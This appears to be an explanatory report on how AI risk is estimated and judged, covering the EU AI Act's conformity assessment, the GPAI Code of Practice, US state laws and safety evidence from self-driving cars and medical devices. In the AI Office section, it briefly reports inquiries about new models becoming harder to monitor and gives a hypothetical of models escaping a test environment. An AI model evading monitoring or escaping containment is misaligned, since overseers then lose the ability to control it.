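Official guidance from AESIA uses similar scores in an example about software that recommends employees for promotion and might leak their personal data. The provider rates the probability of a leak at 3 out of 3 and its impact at 4 out of 5, which gives a risk of 12. Access controls reduce the risk to 4, the highest score the provider may accept under its own limit. But a score of 4 could mean an unlikely leak with a high impact (1 × 4) or a probable leak with a low impact (2 × 2). The score alone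 does not show which, and AESIA itself calls the scoring "a qualitative and subjective exercise", so the file should record both ratings and the reasons for them.

Real assessments have gaps too, as the GAO found at US federal agencies. A pilot project that Lee and colleagues use as a case study shows that even a detailed case can leave a reader unsure what a number means. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, but in the pilot the language model GPT-4o replaced one of them. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the evaluation used 200 synthetic bids to compare how consistent the two kinds of pair were. The average inconsistency was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the model.

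The case study compares its 5% limit with both the change in inconsistency, −0.2%, and the new level, 2.8%. Both are below 5%, so the verdict is the same here, but it might differ in a less favourable case, because a limit of 5 percentage points on the change would allow inconsistency to rise to 8%. The unit is also unclear. Since 2.8% of 200 bids is 5.6, the figure can't simply be the share of bids on which the reviewers disagreed. Consistency is also at best an indicator of the risk of unfair decisions, because two reviewers who make the same mistakes are still consistent.

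### Ten claims at 95%

A safety case often needs several claims to be true at once. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model that could cause serious harm is safe only if its restrictions work, nobody modifies it to get round them, and nobody steals it. If each of these claims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 86%. For ten such claims it is

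0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A reader who sees ten claims, each marked "95%", could easily assume that the whole case is about 95% certain.

The figure of 60% depends on the claims being independent. If they could only be false together, for example because they all relied on the same test set and its labels might be wrong, the chance that all ten are true would still be 95%. If at most one could be false, it would be 50%. A developer who doesn't know how the claims depend on each other can only say that the chance is between 50% and 95%.

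Passing a test at 95% confidence also doesn't make a claim 95% likely to be true. In the earlier example, 14% of the versions that passed the 119-case test had the higher of the two miss rates, so a claim that a passing version had the lower rate would be true 86% of the time. Ten independent claims, each 86% likely to be true, would all be true about 22% of the time.

One remedy is to require more confidence in each claim. If each of the ten claims has at most a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that any of them is false is at most 5%, even if the claims depend on one another. Tests would then need more cases. To have only a 0.5% chance of passing software that misses 2.5% of collapsed lungs, the developer would need 210 collapses without a miss instead of 119. This level of confidence is even harder to reach for claims based on judgement, because few experts can honestly say they are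 99.5% sure how radiologists will behave.

The developer can also combine the numbers before comparing them with a limit. Suppose Design A really misses 3% of collapsed lungs, or 12 a year, but doctors notice 85% of the misses in time. The claim about the miss rate is false, yet the hospital would have only 0.9 serious harms a year, because the doctors do better than the developer assumed. The chance that every claim is true can therefore be much lower than the chance that the system meets its limit. A Monte Carlo simulation can estimate the chance of meeting the limit directly. The template for threshold arguments from Lee and colleagues takes a similar approach and includes an analysis of correlations. Combining works for quantities, but not for a claim such as "nobody has stolen the model".

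A second argument can strengthen a doubtful claim. For example, the developer could add a hospital trial to the test on stored scans. The trial helps less if it and the test can both go wrong for the same reason, such as the same doctors mislabelling scans.

Lee and colleagues also mention Subjective Logic, which divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. If belief is 0.8 and the other 0.2 is uncertainty, the claim needs more evidence. If the 0.2 is disbelief instead, there is already some evidence against the claim, so the developer may need to change the design. A single figure of 80% would hide this difference. The method still depends on someone choosing the three values sensibly.

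Another view is that some doubts shouldn't be expressed as percentages, because an estimate gives the size of the risk, while the argument has to show that the evidence is relevant to the claim. Lee and colleagues tend toward this view when they ask developers to state what kind of reasoning supports each claim and to check that the reasoning is valid for that claim. Suppose a reviewer finds that the test set for Design A contained no scans from the portable scanner. Lowering the confidence from 95% to 90% would be arbitrary, and the developer could instead test the software on scans from that scanner.

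That is the right response to a gap the developer can close. Other doubts, such as how carefully radiologists will read scans two years from now, remain even after the developer has answered every known objection. If reviewers only marked each claim as accepted or rejected, they would overlook how ten small doubts add up. The developer should account for these doubts by widening the range of the estimate.

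## How do regulators and assessors use the numbers?

Before a high-risk AI system can go on sale in the EU, the system and its provider's documentation must be checked against the AI Act in a conformity assessment. An outside assessor does this for some systems, and the provider does it alone for many others. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk for them to compare the estimate with.

### Which systems need an outside assessor?

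Outside assessors under EU product law are called notified bodies. They are mostly private organisations that a national authority has authorised to check certain kinds of product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) shows which procedures apply to which types of system. The table simplifies that mapping and adds a change for machinery from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which contains the July 2026 amendments.

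| System | Procedure | Who checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening, exam grading and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | Annex VII, or Annex VI if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | A notified body, or the provider |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |
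| Cars, aircraft and machinery | The sector's own rules, which are to take over the AI Act's requirements | Depends on the sector |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

The chest-scan software follows the product-law route because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment anyway. If a system falls into two categories, product law takes priority. Software that reads scans and also decides which emergency patients doctors see first would therefore go through only the medical device procedure.

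### When the provider assesses itself

Under internal control, the provider of a CV-screening tool makes the three checks set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. It verifies that its quality management system, its procedures for design, testing, data and risk management, meets the Act's requirements. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies. It also verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after release match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which the tool needs for sale in the EU.

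Suppose the provider decides that women's pass rate must be at least 0.8 times men's, and its test gives 0.82. The provider has chosen the criterion, run the test and judged the result itself. The third check can still catch faults, such as when the file describes a quarterly review of the ratio but nobody has arranged to collect the data. It is much less likely to reveal that 0.8 was a poor criterion.

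The Act's preamble defends this arrangement as a starting point because professional certifiers have experience mainly of product safety, and risks to fundamental rights are different in kind. Their lack of experience is a reason to do without them for now, but also to train more assessors.

### What an outside assessor may inspect

The procedure for outside assessment, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, gives the notified body far more than a file to read:

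1. The provider applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. This stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most lenient verdict.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data that the provider used for training, validation and testing.
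4. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. If every other reasonable means has failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If the training data broke the rules, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
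7. After release, it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The provider must also report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment.

Since the July 2026 amendments, most of these powers also apply on the product-law route, so the assessor of the chest-scan software would have them too.

### Passing, questioning and rejecting a figure

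Suppose a notified body receives the model entry for Design A, which gives a residual risk of one serious harm a year. The body can quickly confirm that the developer set the criterion before the test, as the Act requires, and that the calculations are correct. It accepts the figure if the evidence behind the numbers is also sound.

The assessor might then question the assumption that the test scans resemble the hospital's, 10% of which come from the old portable scanner. With access to the test data, it could count the portable scans. Suppose it found only 12 among the 471 collapsed lungs in the test, and two of the six misses were on those 12. The miss rate would be about 17% on portable scans and 0.9% on the rest. Weighted for the hospital's mix, the overall miss rate would be 0.1 × 17% + 0.9 × 0.9%, or about 2.5%, nearly double the test's apparent 1.3%. That would equal the permitted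 rate before any allowance for luck, so the assessor could ask for a new test with more portable scans.

The assessor's own tests could lead it to reject the software. Even a small retest can expose a false claim about the miss rate, though it is much less useful for confirming a true one. Suppose the assessor tried the software on 200 new cases of collapsed lung and it missed 11. If the true miss rate were 2.5%, the software would miss 11 or more only about 1% of the time.

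Assessors find it harder to reject a figure that is accurate but too high. Suppose the developer's criterion had been 20 serious harms a year, and its software met it. The assessor could not cite a legal maximum, but it could point out that late diagnoses caused only five serious harms a year before the hospital had the software, and that medical device law requires the benefits to outweigh the risks. The AI Act also requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, so the assessor could argue against a design if a safer one existed. An assessor that merely felt one serious harm a year was too many would have a weaker case, because it has to give reasons and the provider can appeal.

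Even after a system is certified, a national authority can demand changes under Article 82 if it finds that the system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Jacobs and colleagues add that the CE mark does not protect a provider from lawsuits over a defective product.

### Do the procedures suit AI?

Most EU product laws predate the AI Act, and their assessment procedures were not designed for AI. In one common procedure, an assessor examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then declares that every later copy matches it. This works for a mechanical lock on a lift door, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is inconclusive for AI. Some systems keep learning after the examination, and others behave in ways that an assessor could not predict from a single inspection. They therefore want assessors to examine the provider's organisation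 as well as the product, and to keep checking both over time.

On the product-law route, the AI Act of 2024 let assessors test the AI system and inspect its data, but it required an audit of the quality management system only if the product's own law did. In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding the audit but deleting the provisions on data and tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would replace one weakness with the opposite one, since under some product laws an assessor could then approve the organisation without testing the AI system.

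The article by Jacobs and colleagues went to press before the final amendments, which address their objection. For products that go to a notified body, the law now covers both things they asked for. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system, keeps the assessor's powers over data and tests, and adds periodic audits.

Other parts of Jacobs and colleagues' criticism still apply. Under the AI Act, AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires outside assessment, even if adding AI makes the product more dangerous. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, including some in the highest risk class. Custom-made software for life-or-death diagnoses can therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, which Jacobs and colleagues call a failure of legislative design.

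A manufacturer can also avoid assessment by a notified body if the law covering the product lets it rely on harmonised standards instead. The amendments confirm this option for products that contain high-risk AI, as long as the standards cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. They do not change internal control, so the CV-screening provider still checks its quality management system once, with no outside audits afterwards.

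Jacobs and colleagues work at Germany's national accreditation body, which vets outside assessors, so they might favour more outside assessment. But readers can check their main points against the text of the law, and legislators evidently agreed with one of those points.

By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments mostly bought time. The two criticisms are compatible, because a provider could spend a great deal on documents while nobody outside the company ever tested its product. An independent test on 200 new cases would probably improve the accuracy of a risk figure more than another hundred pages in the file.

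### The position at the end of 2026

Providers do not yet have to go through any of these procedures, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products. According to the amendments, the rules were delayed because standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems and the first written for the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared two older standards with the Act's list of duties and found that neither the general quality standard ISO 9001 nor the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers reporting serious incidents or communicating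 with authorities.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, helps a provider show that it has sound procedures, but it creates no presumption that a particular risk is acceptable. A biometrics provider also cannot avoid using a notified body by applying EN 18286 alone. That exemption depends on standards for the AI Act's technical requirements, such as risk management and accuracy, which are separate from the quality management duty.

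The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. EN 18286 took at least two and a half months to go from publication to citation. If prEN 18228 is published in March 2027 as planned and takes as long to be cited, providers will have about six months to use it before the first deadline. According to VDE, another draft, prEN 18285, would list the kinds of evidence notified bodies need for each requirement, to help them assess systems consistently. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how manufacturers can combine the AI Act's risk management with that of their product laws.

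Outsiders have struggled to follow the development of standards for the EU AI Act. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness. Her request matters for risk estimates because the Act leaves so much to the standards. If the standards also let providers decide the acceptable level of risk, people affected by AI systems have an interest in knowing who argued for that.

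The assessors need approval too. Notified bodies that already work under product laws may assess AI for now if they meet conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Applicants use a new list of codes to specify their fields. An assessor of the chest-scan software would need one code for medical devices and probably another for AI that processes images.

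The routes may change again. The July amendments moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. By August 2028, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. The provisions it must reflect include risk management, quality management and monitoring, but not Annex VII, so an assessor's access to training data will depend on the machinery rules. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) belong to a separate proposal on medical devices that would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which could change the route for the chest-scan software.

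### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but general-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined that year. A provider that doesn't sign must show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that it complies with the Act in some other way.

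Commitment 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm, using methods at least as good as the state of the art, and then to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate does not have to be a number. A provider could describe the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks as "moderate", as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, or as a 1–5% chance of €1–10 billion in damage. Only the last can be used to calculate expected damage, and even that gives a range of €10 million to €500 million.

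Commitment 4 covers how a provider decides whether systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, the provider normally defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and it may add risk estimates. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that its tests missed a capability or that a safeguard will fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk far enough. The Code therefore requires a decision based on something measurable, but this can be a capability threshold, so the provider doesn't have to state how much harm it considers acceptable.

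Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report, of which the public gets at most a summary. The report describes the model, the risk analysis and the safeguards, and explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, like the "reasons to revise" in the entry for Design A. For example, if a provider relied on a model's inability to find new software flaws, evidence that the model could find them would undermine the case for release.

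The Code also assigns responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines its four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If different people own a risk and provide assurance on it, whoever wants to release the model is less likely to also decide the final risk estimate.

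Signing the Code gives a provider less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. Under the July amendments, such codes create no presumption of conformity, although providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

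The first known inquiries concern incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a news report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to a Commission spokesperson, it wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As the spokesperson described it, the request does not include a probability of harm, but the answers could be used to test one. If a company had estimated that its models would escape from a test environment once in ten years, two escapes in one year would be strong evidence against the estimate.

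In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society organisations and their co-signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the EU relies too heavily on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the amount of computing used. The AI Office already has the legal power to run its own evaluations, but the signatories want it to have the capacity to do so. This matters because a Model Report can be complete and well argued and still contain a wrong test result.

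The amendments also made the AI Office solely responsible for many AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If a company built a CV-screening tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office, instead of a national authority, would supervise the tool. The office could inspect the company's premises, order the company to explain the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for refusing to cooperate. The Commission would be responsible for any outside assessment such a system needed, but would have a notified body carry it out at the provider's expense.

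### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. The best-known federal document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use. NIST asks organisations to identify the possible effects of an AI system, estimate how likely and how large they are, and choose which risks to deal with first. It also asks them to record the risks they cannot measure, so that nobody mistakes an unmeasured risk for a low one. NIST deliberately does not set an acceptable level of risk.

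Two states have passed laws on frontier models, and bank supervisors have guidance on models of all kinds.

| | Is a risk number required? | Who sees the assessment? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No | Whoever the organisation chooses | Nothing, unless a contract or another law refers to the framework |
| California's SB 53 | No | The public sees summaries, and a state agency sees more | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
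| New York's RAISE Act | No | The public and a new state office | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Bank guidance on model risk | No fixed limit, but banks compare predictions with outcomes | The bank's own reviewers and government examiners | Supervisors can act if poorly controlled models make a bank unsafe |

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

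The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of certain kinds of incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no minimum probability, so one company could apply the phrase to a 1% chance of such an incident and another only to a 10% chance, and neither would have to disclose its figure.

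California's attorney general can fine a company for failing to publish the documents, breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These penalties do not depend on whether the state considers the risk acceptable. A company could comply by promising little and keeping that promise. Missing a precise, ambitious promise could break the law, which gives companies a reason to choose vague wording, although publication also lets customers and researchers compare companies.

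New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to resemble California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The biggest difference between the two laws is that New York requires companies to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of establishing that it happened, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Faster reports help the state respond, but their first figures will often be rough.

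Banks have had others check their models for longer than any other industry. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked them to keep an inventory of their models and have each one tested by people who had not built it. The reviewers needed enough expertise to find mistakes and enough influence to get them corrected. They also compared a model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 200 of 10,000 loans would default and 300 did, the reviewers had to find out whether the model was wrong or the economy had changed.

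This kind of check works because loan defaults, unlike catastrophes, are common enough to count. Bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps the principle of independent review but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

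## What have self-driving cars and medical devices shown in practice?

Regulators of self-driving cars and medical devices already ask for evidence about risk, and both have been in use long enough for outsiders to compare that evidence with what happened.

### From an acceptable risk to a test distance

A self-driving car can cause a crash even when nothing in it is broken, for example by braking hard because its camera mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. The standard ISO 21448 covers such cases, which ISO (2022) attributes to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that either the designers specified the wrong behaviour or the system performs too poorly. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor.

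Under ISO 21448, the maker sets an acceptance criterion and then a validation target. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes this target as the hours or miles of testing needed to ensure that the system meets the criterion. The standard also permits criteria without numbers, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that it heavily promotes numerical ones, from which makers can derive a target.

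Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, follow the standard's own example, automatic emergency braking. With invented figures, the steps look like this:

1. Hazard: the car brakes for no reason, and the car behind may run into it.
2. Benchmark: the maker looks up how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. If all vehicles in a country cover 500 billion miles a year and have 250,000 such collisions, there is one every 2 million miles.
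3. Criterion: the system may brake for no reason no more often than that. The maker adds a safety factor of 2, which makes the limit once in 4 million miles.
4. Validation target: if false braking occurs independently and at a steady rate, the rule of three applies. The maker must therefore drive 12 million miles without a single case to show at 95% confidence that the system meets the criterion.

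A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need six to seven months to drive the required test distance. If the system braked falsely once, that distance would rise to 19 million miles.

The benchmark is strict in one way, because most false braking does not lead to a collision. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that it leaves out the rear-end collisions that emergency braking fails to prevent, so it can overstate the benefit weighed against false braking.

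The same derivation becomes impractical for a self-driving car, because the maker has to consider deaths, which are much rarer than rear-end collisions. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much road testing for self-driving cars that still need a driver on standby as for today's driver assistance. That distance is feasible, but it isn't derived from the acceptable risk. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the testing and found that all of them had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

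### Europe's number and the UN's safety case

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of self-driving cars to define acceptability criteria and derive validation targets from them. A footnote suggests an overall criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the car is no more dangerous than comparable transport.

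The EU's limit of one death in 10 million hours is close to the overall target for aircraft, which was about one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours. Aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours is lower because it applies to each of about 100 possible failures.

No manufacturer could demonstrate the EU figure by driving before release, because that would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour. The authorities therefore examine the manufacturer's safety argument, audit its safety management, run tests in selected traffic situations and require reports on cars in service. If they are satisfied, the law treats the residual risk as acceptable.

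A cap on sales limits the harm if that judgement is wrong. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year in the EU. If all 1,500 ran for 3,000 hours a year and only just met the criterion, they would cause 0.45 deaths a year on average. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the cap, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h.

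In June 2026, governments at the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved worldwide requirements for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test methods, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

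Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the UN text, finds no quantitative performance requirements in it. The draft instead centres on a safety case, which must cover the roads, weather and traffic for which the manufacturer designed the system. It also includes rules such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but no test could show that a car will never break such a rule.

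A manufacturer can fit a safety case to its own design, which would be hard with a single worldwide test. But two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is "unreasonable". The EU footnote at least gives them a figure to discuss.

The forum approved two versions because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States among those that voted for the global technical regulation on 24 June. Each country must now decide how to apply it at home. The other version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it will take effect at the end of January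 2027 at the earliest.

### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Before it releases new software, it checks the vehicle, its driving and the surrounding operations against acceptability criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Waymo's safety researchers, describes what the criteria cover, including predicted collision risk, performance in simulated emergencies, compliance with traffic rules and cybersecurity. It does not give the limits a release must meet, so readers can judge the process but not how strict it is.

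Waymo compares how its software responds to emergencies with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. In a 2022 study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each one with either the model driver or Waymo's software controlling the car that had to react to another driver's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Such simulations can cover deadly situations without endangering anyone, but the results depend on how realistically the simulated cars and people behave.

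### What 271 million miles show

Waymo also publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes on the road with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

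| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human rate. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at about 170 million miles, so the rise to 95% could easily be due to chance. Waymo also excludes a crash from this category until it has obtained the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be about 90%.

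The reductions differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so it includes those where someone else drove into a Waymo.

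### Choosing the human driver

Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo uses police records for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding motorways, in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Human drivers would be expected to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are fairly similar, so the difference in benchmarks explains most of the gap between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles.

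Police records also miss many crashes. Waymo assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no correction for serious-injury crashes or crashes that deploy an airbag, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

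A mismatch of units could have a larger effect. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles per mile, so it has to compare them with crashed human-driven vehicles per mile. Because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, using crashes per mile instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Critics also object that average drivers are too easy to beat, because they include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, often in old cars. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change safety on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But the UN rules refer to a competent driver, a higher standard. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs. On the age of cars, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million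 miles, which found that its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models.

Another objection is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that its measure includes people outside the taxi. It also points out that crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, and these do not depend on whether anyone is inside. This is a good reply, although empty trips may still explain some of the drop in injuries.

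Cheap robotaxis might also lead people to travel more. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% to cancel the benefit. That figure is too low for the trips Waymo replaces, because with an 82% lower crash rate, the total mileage of those trips would have to grow to more than five times its original level before they caused more injury crashes.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Philip Koopman and William Widen, 2024) makes the more basic criticism that a good average safety record is not enough if a car drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists address part of this criticism, but crash statistics capture little of the dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. No child had been hit, so the hazard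 would not have appeared in the injury figures.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used in their mileage calculation, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would only be approaching the distance needed to show that its rate is no higher. Deaths have occurred, however. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo did not cause that crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it.

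The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. It isn't proof, because some kinds of crash are unusually deadly. Waymo also leaves motorways out of the comparison, and it rarely snows in the cities where it operates, so the results provide little evidence about safety on motorways or in snow.

The comparison also combines many software versions. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, and human drivers would have three or four serious crashes over a month of that mileage. If the whole fleet used a new version for that month, and the version was half as dangerous as human drivers, it would have one or two serious crashes, too few to distinguish it from them. The combined record therefore supports confidence in Waymo's release process more than in any particular release.

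### The hazard that Cruise missed

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had also reported that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. As it pulled over, the robotaxi dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

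The rule to pull over was a safety measure, since a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash. EU Regulation 2022/1426 similarly requires a car that has been in an accident to aim to stop and to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a safe standstill. The manoeuvre makes sense when the software has correctly identified what the car hit, but not when a person may be underneath. Engineers could have found this hazard with an event tree that started with the car hitting a pedestrian and traced what the software would do next. A target for the number of collisions could not have revealed it, because such a target doesn't cover what the car does after a collision.

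Road testing would probably have missed it too. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of seeing at least one such crash was between 5% and 39%.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. Cruise had also failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging, and later paid NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In 2026, NHTSA began to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs lists behaviour after a crash among the topics.

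### How medical device makers estimate risk

ISO 14971, the corresponding standard for medical devices, requires the same kind of loop as the AI Act, from identifying hazards to collecting information after release. It likewise leaves the manufacturer to set the criteria for acceptable risk beforehand.

ISO 14971 includes a step between the hazard and the harm called the hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. In the chest-scan example, it occurs when neither the software nor the radiologist notices a patient's collapsed lung in time. The original version of the software leads to four such cases in 20,000 scans, a probability of 0.02%. Half of these patients suffer serious harm, so the risk is 0.02% × 50% = 0.01% per scan, or two serious harms a year.

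Separating these two probabilities shows who can estimate each one. Software engineers can help estimate how often patients end up in the hazardous situation, but they need doctors to judge how often that situation leads to harm.

### What the FDA looks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices by comparing each one with a similar device already on the market. The maker has to show that its device is at least as safe and effective, which is a "no worse than" criterion. For a new type of device without a suitable comparison, the FDA can set requirements that later devices must also meet.

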